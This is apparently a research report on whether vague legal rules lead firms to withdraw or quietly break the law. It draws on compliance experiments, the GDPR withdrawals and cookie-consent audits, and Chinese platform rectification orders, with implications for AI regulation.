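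Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms. The effects differed once participants had that information, and a norm of non-compliance had a much greater effect than a norm of compliance. A second study found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest. In these experiments, vagueness changed little on its own but mattered when combined with another motive. This is consistent with the traffic-light result, since every participant in that experiment was paid to hurry.

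Firms also watch one another. If one AI company publishes a nearly empty training data summary and the regulator does nothing, its competitors learn something about enforcement and gain an excuse to do the same. This evidence suggests that a company that publishes a thorough summary would influence them much less.

### Unclear duties and unclear penalties

In *Are all legal probabilities created equal?*, several hundred students in Israel and the United States were less inclined to obey imprecise laws than inconsistently enforced ones. Because they were answering questions about a hypothetical scenario, they gave up nothing by complying.

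In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Tom Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) had participants decide, with real money at stake, whether to take an action that paid them but exposed them to a chance of being caught and fined. They varied the precision of the information participants received about the size of the fine and the chance of being caught, while keeping the averages constant. In general, participants were less willing to take the action when the fine or the chance of detection was less certain. One of the three researchers had predicted the opposite from earlier research, and they describe their conclusions as tentative.

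Uncertainty about punishment seems to deter people, while uncertainty about the duty itself seems to make them more lax. The reason may be that an unclear duty gives people an excuse. They can believe that the law permits whatever is convenient, whereas people who are unsure only whether an inspector will come still know that the conduct is forbidden.

If this holds for companies, a regulator should define duties clearly and keep its inspections unpredictable. Baker and colleagues suggest random audits for securities fraud and short, intensive bursts of drink-driving checks. They argue that people accept luck in who gets caught much more readily than luck in how severely someone is punished. In 1982, a New York judge caused public outrage and was censured after tossing a coin to choose between a jail sentence of twenty days and one of thirty.

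Calford and DeAngelo (2020), in *Ambiguity & Enforcement*, conclude from their theoretical model that an agency trying to reduce crime should hide its enforcement plans if potential offenders dislike uncertainty, but publish them if offenders like it. Since secrecy should not affect a firm that cares only about its average payoff, the laboratory finding is most likely to apply to small firms and cautious managers.

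### Editors and lawyers

Some people break a vague rule because they do not know how to follow it, whereas the economic models treat non-compliance as a choice. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, compared specific instructions with a vague standard. Specific instructions led to better performance when participants needed information and guidance, as in an editing task.

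The same detailed rule could help one company and do nothing for another, even if both were trying to comply, because they differ in how much guidance they need. A small developer that has never tested a model for dangerous abilities is much like an inexperienced editor, and a list of required tests would probably improve its work. A laboratory that designed those tests has less to learn from the list and might do only what is on it.

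Legal advice may not protect companies from the self-serving readings that appear in experiments with students. *Anchoring Legal Standards* (2016) found that an anchor, a reference point that people meet before making a judgment, shifted how both students and experienced lawyers applied legal standards. The effect appeared in problems about accidents, company law and copyright, both when participants answered on a numerical scale and when they chose between two answers.

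Anchoring may explain the drift that Raskolnikov described in tax practice. A lawyer who has just seen a deal go through at 80 per cent may take that figure as the starting point for the next client, even without pressure to please. Anchors could also work in the other direction: if a regulator's first published example of a "sufficiently detailed" summary were very thorough, lawyers might advise more detail than the words alone would suggest. These experiments measured how people judge a standard, though, and a company can accept its lawyer's cautious reading and still ignore it.

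### What the designs leave out

Companies differ from these participants in ways that could make them more or less likely to follow rules. *Why people follow rules* concludes that unconditional respect for rules, together with social expectations, explains most rule-following, even where people have no outside incentive to obey. A company has no conscience, so it may have no equivalent of the 31 per cent who waited in the worst version of the traffic-light task. But an engineer or compliance officer may still refuse to sign something profitable. Companies also deal with the same regulator for years and have reputations to protect, whereas the traffic-light participants made their decision once.

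The small stakes are another problem. Moving on yellow was worth 15 pence, and people who ignore that amount may not ignore a large market. A bigger temptation could strengthen the effect of vagueness, or it could make people break clear and vague rules alike, so that vagueness would matter less.

The most serious gap in these experiments, for studying the choice between withdrawal and non-compliance, is that none gave participants separate options to comply, withdraw or break the rule. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, refusing the profitable action was the only way to obey, so complying and withdrawing were the same choice. In the traffic-light task, participants could wait or break the rule, but they could not take their money elsewhere. In the Jena experiment, doing less of the activity counted as more careful compliance, so nearly giving it up would have looked like extreme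 care. A company with an AI product can sell it with thorough safeguards, sell it with none, or not sell it, and an experiment has to distinguish all three.

### An experiment with all three choices

An experiment could have each participant run the hypothetical testing company from the economic models, with the same testing costs and penalty of 50. A referee would draw the amount of testing required. Participants could also decline to sell, which would cost and earn them nothing. They would all need enough starting money to cover a penalty, because one they couldn't fully pay would deter them less.

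The market should be worth 35 units to some participants and 50 to others. At 41, the value used in the earlier illustration, leaving beats staying by fewer than 2 units at a standard deviation of 15, and staying beats leaving by the same small margin at 25. Participants might not notice such a difference. At 35 and 50, the best choices are further apart:

| Value of the market | Clear rule | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 15 | Standard deviation 25 |
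|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Sell, 20 units of testing | Sell, 28 units | Do not sell | Do not sell |
| 50 | Sell, 20 units of testing | Sell, 28 units | Sell, 31 units | Sell, no testing |

Participants with other motives would depart from this table. Those who dislike uncertainty would abandon the market worth 50 as the rule became vaguer, and those who respect rules for their own sake would keep testing about 20 units at a standard deviation of 25, where testing is unprofitable.

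Half of the participants should see the odds, and the other half should see only the word "adequate" and a few past decisions by the referee. If people use unclear wording as an excuse, more of the second group would sell without testing. Before participants choose, the experimenter should ask all of them how much testing they think the referee will require, and pay them for accurate answers. This would separate a participant who expects 20 units and does none from one who expects 5 and does 5, since only the first is knowingly breaking the rule. Some sessions should use teams of compliance officers and company lawyers, because students' willingness to walk away from a made-up market may be a poor guide to theirs.

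In a final round, the referee would announce the amount of testing required and let everyone choose again. This is the return test without the other legal changes that usually come at the same time. In the market worth 35, with a standard deviation of 15, the requirement would exceed 35 units about one time in six, and participants who had stayed out would have been right to do so. The rest of the time, staying out would be an over-withdrawal, and the experimenter could count how many participants came back.

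## Services withdrawn from Europe when the GDPR took effect

When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, companies with European users could comply, ignore it or leave the European market, three options that the laboratory experiments never offered together. Many companies left, at least for a while. It is harder to establish why, because the GDPR was both expensive to comply with and unclear.

### American newspapers

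By August 2018, Joseph O'Connor had found 1,071 news sites that Europeans could not read, most of them American and some Canadian, according to Moore in *Over 1,000 US news sites still unavailable in EU following GDPR*. He began his list after he could not open local coverage of the shooting that killed five people at the Capital Gazette in Annapolis, Maryland. Nieman Lab reported in August that about a third of the 100 largest US newspapers, including Newsday, the Dallas Morning News and the New York Daily News, were blocking Europeans.

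O'Connor counted websites, and one company could account for hundreds of them. Lee Enterprises had about 300 publications and digital products, according to the Gateway Journalism Review. Engadget's *Major US news sites are still blocking Europeans due to GDPR* (2018) quotes Lee's spokesperson calling the block good for "our local media clients", so Lee may also have made the decision for papers it did not own.

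Afroz, Javed and colleagues (2018), in *A Bestiary of Blocking*, tested 7,081 popular websites from London, Sofia and Frankfurt before and after the GDPR took effect. Afterwards, 74 of the sites no longer worked from any of the three cities. Of these, 47 showed a notice that mentioned the GDPR or legal reasons, and all 47 were local news sites. They included the student newspapers of Penn State and the University of Nebraska, which are unlikely to have sought their own legal advice on European data protection law, so a hosting company probably made the decision for them. The other 27 sites gave only vague errors, so some may have failed for unrelated reasons.

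Outside local news, few sites blocked European visitors. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) found only 42 that did among 27,303 of the most visited sites in the EU, the United States, Canada and the world. Most of the sites in the sample, though, drew nearly all their visitors from Europe and could hardly have blocked them.

Lee pointed to its small European readership. Tronc, which owned the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times, told European readers in a notice that it was looking for "technical compliance solutions", according to Digiday's *US sites continue to block European visitors post-GDPR*. Six months later the company, by then called Tribune Publishing, was still investigating them. The Chicago Tribune was still blocking Europeans in May 2019.

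Other publishers had ways to keep serving European readers on the first day. NPR let them choose between accepting its terms and reading a plain-text site. The Washington Post sold them a subscription without advertising or tracking for an extra $30 a year, according to Nieman Lab's *Welcome to GDPR* (2018). It was unclear whether a publisher could lawfully charge readers for privacy, but a plain-text site raised few legal doubts. A local paper could therefore have kept serving European readers, although it would have earned almost nothing from them.

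Chris Pedigo of Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, told the Gateway Journalism Review that papers were weighing risk against reward under a law the courts had barely tested, and were "waiting for the dust to settle". Susan McGregor, a journalism researcher at Columbia University, told the same publication that it was unclear how exposed American publishers were. She thought the danger was small for papers with few European readers, since the law would affect a publisher only if someone filed a complaint. If she was right, these papers would have risked little by quietly not complying, yet hundreds of them blocked European readers.

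Tribune Publishing sold the Los Angeles Times to Patrick Soon-Shiong in 2018, and in late November a spokeswoman said the paper's technology team hoped to reopen its site to Europeans within weeks. The Times was also about to reopen its Western Europe bureau. The Chicago Tribune faced the same law but kept its site closed to Europeans, so the difference probably came from how much each owner wanted foreign readers.

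The return test is harder to apply because regulators clarified the law in that same month, November 2018. Many American sites had not known whether they were "targeting" people in the EU and so had to comply, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued guidance on the question. But The Times described its return as a technical matter, and few other papers seem to have followed. Top10VPN found in May 2019 that 42 per cent of US news sites still blocked Europeans, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine. O'Connor's list had grown to 1,361 sites by 2019, though he may simply have found more of them.

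Some newspapers may have learned from the guidance that the law did cover them, in which case a clear rule gave them no reason to lift their blocks. How many blocks remain in 2026 is unclear, since both counts are seven years old.

### Apps and online services that closed

To return to Europe, Instapaper added European users' rights to its privacy policy and began publishing every change to the policy. Neither step required further guidance from regulators, so the company could probably have taken both before the deadline.

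Klout, a service that scored people's influence on social media, shut down worldwide on 25 May 2018. Its owner, Lithium Technologies, said that the service no longer fitted its strategy and that the GDPR had only brought the closure forward. Gravity Interactive cut off European players of its online game Ragnarok Online but kept the game running elsewhere. The game was first released in 2002 and may not have earned enough in Europe to pay for changing how it handled players' data.

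Lists of services withdrawn that week mix partial withdrawals with complete ones. The law firm Freshfields listed Twitter among companies that had "ceased operations in Europe", although Twitter had only shut its apps for Roku, Xbox and Android TV devices. Unroll.me, which cleared unwanted subscriptions out of people's inboxes, shut out its EU customers entirely. Its owner sold market research drawn from users' emails, so the service's departure may have been a result that EU legislators wanted.

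*GDPR*, by Brent Ozar Unlimited, gives an unusually detailed account of why the small American company, which trains database administrators, withdrew from the EU. Students often sent it information about their databases by unencrypted email, and copies ended up on its mail server, laptops, phones and search indexes. The company read the GDPR as requiring it, when asked to delete the data, to remove every copy, keep proof that it had done so and produce the proof for European authorities. Only 5 per cent of its revenue came from the EU, so it stopped selling there.

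By the clear-rule test, the company seems to have withdrawn because of cost. It believed it knew what the law required and judged compliance too expensive. But it may have overestimated how much record-keeping regulators would expect from a small firm. If so, clearer rules might have kept it in Europe.

The Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, blocked European visitors from its own website even though it had already advised American marketers on how to comply with the GDPR. Econsultancy noted that the association had not said which parts of the regulation were giving it trouble.

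### Apps on Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest estimate of what Europe lost. The study covers 4.1 million apps recorded in quarterly checks of Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, and that number fell by almost a third within a year.

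They also estimated how many new apps never appeared. A simple count would have exaggerated the fall, because their method often missed apps for their first few months and so under-counted the newest ones. They therefore grouped apps by the quarter of their launch and compared the groups when they had reached the same age. They regressed the logarithm of the number of apps in a group on the group's age and whether it was launched after the GDPR. The coefficient for a launch after the GDPR was −0.639, which means that the number of new apps was e^−0.639, or about 53 per cent, of what it had been, a fall of 47 per cent.

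The lost launches matter more than the exits, because the apps that left accounted for only about 3 per cent of use. Developers cannot easily predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successes as well as fewer failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent. In the economists' main model, the long-run value that users get from apps falls by 32 per cent, or by 17.5 per cent if developers can partly predict success. These figures leave out any gain in privacy, and some of the missing apps were presumably ones that the GDPR was meant to stop.

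The GDPR probably did not cause all of this, however. Janßen and colleagues had no control group, because the law affected developers everywhere. In the following year, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 38 to 50 per cent of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The economists take this as a sign of the law's worldwide reach, but it would also fit a cause unrelated to Europe. Apps that left the German version of the store also left the versions for non-EU countries, whereas a developer worried only about European law could have withdrawn from Europe and kept offering the app elsewhere.

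Another obvious possibility is that Google removed many of the apps itself. Daily counts by AppBrain, a company that tracks Google Play, show that more than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Thousands of developers acting separately are unlikely to have caused such a drop, but a clean-up by Google could have. Another half a million apps were gone by the end of April. The count then held steady for a few weeks and began to fall again on 19 May. Over the same months the total on Apple's store barely changed, though Apple had always removed old apps and so had fewer neglected ones left to remove.

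The economists concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. They also pointed out that apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter (30 per cent against 16). But Google had also been threatening to remove apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so a purge by Google would probably have affected the same apps.

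The fall in new launches is better supported, because launches roughly halved on Apple's store too. But the fall began before the law took effect. The economists attribute the early start to developers anticipating the law, though by their own count, posts on developer forums hardly mentioned the GDPR before 2018.

Their October 2019 survey of about 650 German app developers offers more direct evidence of motive. Nearly 14 per cent had temporarily removed at least one app, 6.5 per cent had deleted one, and 8.6 per cent had held back an app that was ready to launch. These shares are far below a third, although developers who had given up entirely were unlikely to reply. Asked about difficulties, 86 per cent mentioned administrative burdens, 48 per cent extra costs and 37 per cent a lack of knowledge about the regulation's details.

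One developer removed several small apps to reduce risk and because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". This is the clearest case in the evidence of a firm withdrawing products because it could not tell what the law required. As in the economic models, the products withdrawn because of uncertainty were ones that earned little.

### Websites and their outside vendors

A website can also withdraw part of its service. Most sites load code from outside vendors to show advertisements, measure the audience or play video, and these vendors often receive data about each visitor. Johnson and colleagues visited their sample of popular sites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that made the browser appear to be in France. They recorded every outside company that each home page contacted.

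In the week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4. By the end of the year it had returned to its old level.

| Type of vendor | Average per site before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 14.54 | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% |
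| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% |
| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% |
| Privacy compliance | 0.02 | +22.9% | +123.6% |

This study also lacks a control group, and it has only one measurement from before the deadline. The first week's drop is still convincing, since three quarters of it happened within days of the deadline and use fell for every type of vendor except those selling privacy compliance services. The recovery is harder to explain. Vendor use had been growing by about 6 per cent a year before the GDPR, and continued growth at that rate would account for about a fifth of the rebound.

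The recovery in vendor use does not meet the return test, because regulators had not clarified the relevant duties in the sites' favour. They had criticised the industry but fined nobody in it, and many sites were contacting vendors before visitors had a chance to consent. Sites were probably cautious for a few weeks, then relaxed when they saw no penalties. Johnson and colleagues only speculate that this happened, but later events support it. Vendor use fell again in autumn 2020, when the advertising industry revised its system for recording consent, and in spring 2021, when the French regulator set an enforcement deadline.

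Sites with few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European, and they also cut more than sites with no European visitors. The economic models predict this pattern when fines depend on worldwide revenue, and a clear law could produce it as well as an unclear one. But the sites with few European visitors also had the most reason to wonder whether they were "targeting" Europe. The last measurement came only weeks after regulators answered that question, which was too soon to show whether the answer had any effect.

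Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 99 per cent of the time. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, rose from 146 to 171 in a week. Google may have kept its place because its service was better or because it looked legally safer. A small advertising company could lose European business because its customers were nervous, even if it complied with the law.

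### Fixed costs, unclear text and two years' notice

Fixed costs explain much of this evidence. A privacy policy or a system for deleting data costs about the same whether a company has a hundred European users or a million. Lee, the database trainers and many owners of small apps probably left Europe for that reason.

But part of the fixed cost comes from the unclear text. A company that does not know what the GDPR requires has to pay for legal advice, which developers in the German survey listed among their expenses, and the bill is no smaller when its market is small. Clearer drafting would remove some of that cost and might bring back firms that narrowly decided to leave, even if they would say they left purely because of money. The clear-rule test therefore cannot be applied by asking firms whether they left because of cost or doubt.

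Firms had two years to prepare after the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, which weakens the case that ambiguity was the main cause of the withdrawals. The New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN were all open to Europeans on the day it took effect, under the same text that Tronc found difficult. The last-minute cuts in vendors suggest that many firms started late.

Firms knew from the notice when the law would apply, but not exactly what they had to do. The advertising industry released its common consent system just before the deadline, and guidance on which foreign companies the law covered came six months after it. An American publisher that started work in 2016 would have had plenty of time to rebuild its website, but by May 2018 it would still have had no official answer on whether it needed to.

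## Firms that stayed in Europe and broke the GDPR

Most websites stayed open to Europeans when the GDPR took effect, and many of them tracked visitors without valid consent. Part of this tracking happens in the visitor's browser, where researchers can record it, so they have measured this kind of quiet non-compliance unusually well.

Since 2009 the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required websites to get consent before storing or reading anything on a visitor's device that the service does not strictly need. This rule covers most advertising cookies, which are small files that let a company recognise a browser. The GDPR defines what counts as consent.

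### Detecting a breach from outside

Researchers audit websites with crawlers, programs that open thousands of sites in a browser and record what happens. The simplest audits examine only the design of the consent banner. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) crawled the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK in September 2019. They analysed 680 banners from the five most common consent management platforms, companies that sell ready-made banners. A banner passed if visitors had to take a clear action to consent, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was ticked in advance.

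"Dark Patterns after the GDPR", a 2020 study, checked 680 consent pop-ups on popular British websites against minimal requirements based on European law, and only 11.8 per cent passed. Half had no button for refusing everything, 56 per cent ticked boxes in advance, and a third treated actions such as scrolling, or merely visiting the page, as consent. Website owners had a reason to prefer such banners. In an experiment with 40 people in the United States, removing the reject button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

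Even a well-designed banner can record consent that the visitor never gave. Matte, Bielova and Santos checked the consent records stored in the browser by banners built to an advertising-industry standard. About 10 per cent of the sites they checked recorded consent before the visitor had chosen, and about 5 per cent recorded it after the visitor had refused. A site can also record a refusal correctly and track the visitor anyway. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) later examined the cookies themselves on sites that used the same standard. They found tracking before any choice on 86 per cent of sites and after a refusal on 82 per cent.

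In *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection*, Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues compared the cookies that banners declared with the cookies that sites set. They searched almost six million domains for suitable banners and analysed 29,398 sites. Nearly 95 per cent had at least one potential violation, most often a cookie that the banner did not list or listed without a purpose. About 70 per cent assumed consent before the visitor gave it. They could test whether sites obeyed a refusal only where Cookiebot supplied the banner, and two thirds of those sites did not obey it.

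Sites that buy a particular supplier's banner may differ from other sites, so Bouhoula and colleagues built a crawler that can read almost any banner in eleven languages. In separate visits to each site, the crawler accepts cookies, refuses them, closes the banner, saves the default settings or does nothing. It then browses a few more pages and records the cookies, which a trained model sorts by purpose. They crawled 85,443 sites popular in 15 European countries. Of the sites with a banner, 73 per cent set advertising or analytics cookies before the visitor did anything. Of the sites with a reject button, 65 per cent set such cookies after the crawler clicked it.

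The most popular sites were more likely to have a banner, but also more likely to ignore a refusal. Among sites in their countries' top thousand that used these cookies, 24 per cent had no banner, compared with 56 per cent in the least popular group. Of the top sites with a reject button, 70 per cent still tracked visitors who clicked it, compared with 57 per cent in the least popular group.

Mobile apps have the same problem. *A Fait Accompli?* (2021) documents a lack of consent to third-party tracking in a random sample of 1,297 Android apps.

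### What had changed by 2024

Cookie banners have improved since 2018. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites in 30 countries from September 2018 to September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout, the share offering a reject button rose from 3 to 31 per cent. Toubiana works for the French data protection authority, the CNIL.

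Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, crawled 254,148 sites in 31 countries in August and September 2024. They found an accept button on the first page of 88 per cent of banners and a reject button on 45 per cent. Only 15 per cent met their minimum standard. That share is hard to compare with the 2019 figure of 11.8 per cent, because the newer standard also required equally prominent buttons and access to more detailed choices.

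Both studies judged sites mainly by what their banners offered, so they cannot show whether sites had become more likely to obey a refusal. The best evidence on that comes from studies of Cookiebot's customers. Bollinger and colleagues found that 66 per cent of them ignored refusals, and about two years later Bouhoula and colleagues found that 55 per cent did.

### Settled duties and unclear ones

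In the audits, these breaches tended to be more common where the law was clearer, which suggests that unclear law was not their main cause.

| Practice | State of the law | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking optional boxes in advance | Settled: the GDPR's preamble rules it out, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in October 2019 | 56% of 680 UK sites, September 2019 |
| Tracking before the visitor chooses | Settled: the ePrivacy Directive requires consent first | 73% of sites with a banner, 2023 |
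| Tracking after a refusal | Largely settled: a few sites claim a "legitimate interest", which a taskforce of European regulators rejected in 2023 | 65% of sites with a reject button, 2023 |
| Leaving the reject button off the first page | Disputed: most regulators that have addressed it object, but Italy's guidance points the other way | More than half of banners, 2024 |

The sites that tracked people after they refused had the weakest excuse. Only 16 per cent of them relied on legitimate interest, which was a doubtful legal argument, and the rest had no legal argument for the tracking.

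Some duties are unclear. For example, the French regulator treats closing a banner as a refusal, but the Swedish one does not. Denmark's regulator objects to a green accept button, while few others have commented on colour. Still, a site could have avoided most of the breaches in the table without resolving these questions.

Firms sometimes breach a clear duty without meaning to. Bouhoula and colleagues blame a mixture of "ignorance and malice" for the sites that ignored refusals. Many owners do not know which companies' code runs on their pages, and they buy a consent banner expecting it to make them compliant. In 2019, some suppliers' set-up tools still let customers treat scrolling or visiting as consent, even if they had told the tool to check for European visitors. These owners resemble the inexperienced editors in the laboratory experiments, who needed instructions more than incentives.

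### Guidance compared with fines

Economic models imply that if vague rules cause quiet non-compliance, breaches should fall once a regulator clarifies the duty. France offers a rough test of this because the CNIL explained the rule long before it issued its best-known fines for breaking it.

The CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in reject buttons after either date. On 31 December 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites let visitors accept cookies with one click but made refusing harder. By March 2022, 16 per cent more French sites complied, and another 22 per cent did so by September. Between March and September, Google announced it would redesign its banner.

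The best evidence that fines changed sites' behaviour when guidance had not comes from a small sample. Only 81 of the French sites showed a banner throughout the six years, and 34 of those had a reject button at the end. The fines also clarified the law. A company could read the recommendation as advice, but after the decisions it knew that the CNIL considered this design unlawful. Some sites may have changed because they were now convinced the design was unlawful, and others because they feared a penalty. The two reasons can't be told apart from the timing of the changes.

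Compliance also rose sharply across Europe in 2024, and Dimova and colleagues suggest that late-2023 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board may have contributed. But those guidelines deal with which tracking techniques need consent, and would not have helped a site decide where to put its reject button.

Boxes ticked in advance became rarer after the Court of Justice's ruling. Around 2020, studies found them on roughly half of the banners that offered detailed choices, while the 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues found them on 17 per cent. But that study examined only the first page of each banner, so a site could avoid being counted by moving its ticked boxes to the second page. Only 16 per cent of banners had detailed choices on the first page.

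Comparisons between countries show a different pattern from the French case. Dimova and colleagues found that reject buttons were more common in countries whose regulators had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation with the number of enforcement cases was weaker, at 0.42. Nouwens and colleagues found in 2025 that guidance was associated with a compliance rate 2.8 percentage points higher, and that a history of fines made no difference.

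These comparisons probably understate the effect of fines. The 2025 study recorded only whether a country had a history of fines, so a token penalty counted as much as the French ones. Large fines also affect other countries. Google changed its banner throughout the EU after the French decision, which would have raised compliance in countries whose regulators had fined nobody. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases, fines or national guidance, but 43 per cent of its sites had a reject button by 2024, slightly more than in France. The comparisons may also overstate the benefits of guidance, because regulators that publish it tend to be the more active ones.

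Denmark is the main evidence against the view that only fines work. By 2024, 61 per cent of its sites had a reject button, the highest share in the study, although Dimova and colleagues list 15 Danish cases and no fines. This may be partly because consent management platforms supply 84 per cent of Danish banners, and three companies supply most of those. A regulator that persuades one of these companies to change its default design can reach thousands of sites.

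Researchers disagree about how much suppliers matter. In the 2025 study, the choice of supplier explained about 18 per cent of the variation in compliance between sites, while guidance explained less than 1 per cent. Dimova and colleagues found that banners improved at similar times whether or not a supplier had provided them, and concluded that website owners drove the changes. Both could be right, because a supplier's default design can determine which sites comply today even if it didn't cause the improvement.

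### Complaints and the capacity of regulators

For an ordinary website, the chance of punishment has been very small. Dimova and colleagues found 287 cookie-related cases in a public database of GDPR decisions, across all the countries they studied. Bouhoula and colleagues found potential violations on about 62,000 sites in a single crawl. Even if each case had involved a different one of those sites, regulators would have acted against fewer than one in 200 of them. The database is incomplete, but the chance would still be small unless the true number of cases were many times larger.

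Small publishers had less reason to comply than large companies. The CNIL imposed €645 million in cookie fines across 43 cases, and nearly a third of that came from the two decisions of December 2021. A small publisher that read about those decisions could reasonably conclude that the CNIL was pursuing companies like Google. In the economic models, the publisher's expected penalty was close to zero, while a reject button would have reduced its advertising revenue every day.

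Complaints arrive faster than regulators can decide them. In May 2021, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, told roughly 500 websites that their cookie banners broke the law and gave them a chance to fix the problem before it complained formally. It then filed 422 formal complaints, and another 226 in 2022. These 648 complaints are more than twice the number of cookie cases in the database. Many authorities lack the staff to keep up, and a case against a well-funded company can take years.

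The warnings themselves had some effect. Dimova and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the sites had fixed their banners by August 2021. Many of the fixes were probably partial, since noyb still filed 422 complaints. Among all sites that used the same supplier, OneTrust, the share with a reject button rose from 33 per cent in March 2021 to 47 per cent in December 2022, though the French fines also fell within that period. A letter that names the company and describes its breach may achieve more than general guidance because it removes any doubt about whether the rule applies and makes a penalty seem more likely.

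A clear legal duty can achieve little when enforcement is weak, as in South Korea. Its privacy law requires opt-in consent, much as the GDPR does. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports that 76 per cent of the most popular Korean sites connect to at least one tracker, but only 1.8 per cent show a cookie banner of any kind.

### Whether the audits count arguable cases

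These rates may mix real breaches with arguable ones, because a crawler cannot decide legal questions. Bouhoula and colleagues count analytics cookies together with advertising cookies, although some countries exempt certain kinds of audience measurement from the consent rule. Some of the sites that "ignored" a refusal may therefore have been following their national law. Bollinger and colleagues call the violations they found "potential" because only a court can decide whether a site broke the law, and their figure of 95 per cent includes sites whose only fault was an incomplete list of cookies.

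The objection is much weaker against the audits' narrower findings. The most debatable test in the 2020 study by Nouwens and colleagues was whether refusing took as few clicks as accepting. Without that test, more than half of the sites still fail because they ticked consent boxes in advance, which the GDPR's preamble rules out.

The crawlers also tend to miss more violations than they wrongly report. When Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand, they found 78 that had tracked visitors after a refusal. Their crawler had caught 49 of these and wrongly flagged 5 other sites. They still warn that regulators would have to confirm each case by hand before fining anyone. The archive method misses more, capturing only about half of the banners that people found by hand, so its trend over time is more reliable than its figure for any one year.

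Crawlers also leave some duties untested. The large banner audits did not check whether visitors could withdraw their consent as easily as they had given it, which the GDPR requires. A crawler also can't follow data after it leaves the browser, so a site that passes every test may still sell information it promised to delete. A regulator can find that out only by demanding the company's records or hearing from someone who has seen them.

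## Chinese platforms under rectification orders

Chinese regulators punish even the largest platforms repeatedly, whereas European regulators acted against very few of the websites that tracked people illegally. A Chinese platform can remove a feature, a channel or a whole category of posts instead of leaving its home market, so over-withdrawal in China mostly happens inside services that stay open.

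### From a broad duty to an inspection

The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" (TechNode, 2023). Officials show how they interpret such a broad duty when they summon a company's managers or publish a notice about the company. Many agencies can intervene, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), its local offices and the broadcasting regulator. A former censor at Weibo, a microblogging site, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that "even the Ministry of Agriculture" could order the site to remove posts (*The business of censorship*, 2016).

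The regulator may then set a deadline. In July 2016 the CAC's Beijing office closed news columns at Sina, Sohu, NetEase and iFeng because these commercial portals had produced their own news stories. It also gave them a deadline to revise their sites, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2016). The regulator may instead suspend part of a service briefly. In December 2017 the same office stopped Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, from updating six channels for 24 hours, according to Caixin Global's *Toutiao, Phoenix News Punished for Allegedly Spreading Porn* (2017). Removal from app stores is harsher. People who already have the app can usually keep using it, but nobody new can install it until the removal period ends or the company satisfies the regulator.

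In April 2018, the broadcasting regulator found fault with Neihan Duanzi, ByteDance's joke-sharing app, while checking how well Toutiao had carried out an earlier order, according to the Chinese notice reproduced in Global Voices' *No Laughing Matter* (2018). Because an inspection can uncover further trouble, a company that expects one has a reason to clean up things that no official has mentioned.

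The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI included fines, but regulators deleted them from the final version. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities now prefer to have the company correct its conduct first, and suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Under the final measures alone, a company might lose little by waiting for an order to correct its conduct.

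Chinese firms also get far less time to prepare than the two years the EU allowed before the GDPR applied. The generative AI measures took effect about a month after publication. Rules on human-like AI services, published in April 2026, took effect after three months. Ten government departments issued measures on AI ethics reviews that same month, and these took effect immediately, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by 段, 王 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun. A company that can't adapt in time has to switch something off or break the rule, even if the rule is clear.

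### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

Some political scientists think Chinese leaders keep many instructions vague on purpose, so that officials and firms can experiment and the leaders can then endorse what works and forbid what goes badly. Between 1978 and 2017, central directives on new industries such as e-commerce were mostly open-ended. Directives on public security were more likely than most to be plain prohibitions, so Beijing can evidently write clear rules when it wants to.

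*Amplifying Silence* (Stern and Hassid, 2012) describes "control parables", stories about people who went too far, which teach others to be careful. These stories matter most where nobody knows the limit, because people have little else to guide them. The closure of a popular app could serve as a control parable for every other platform.

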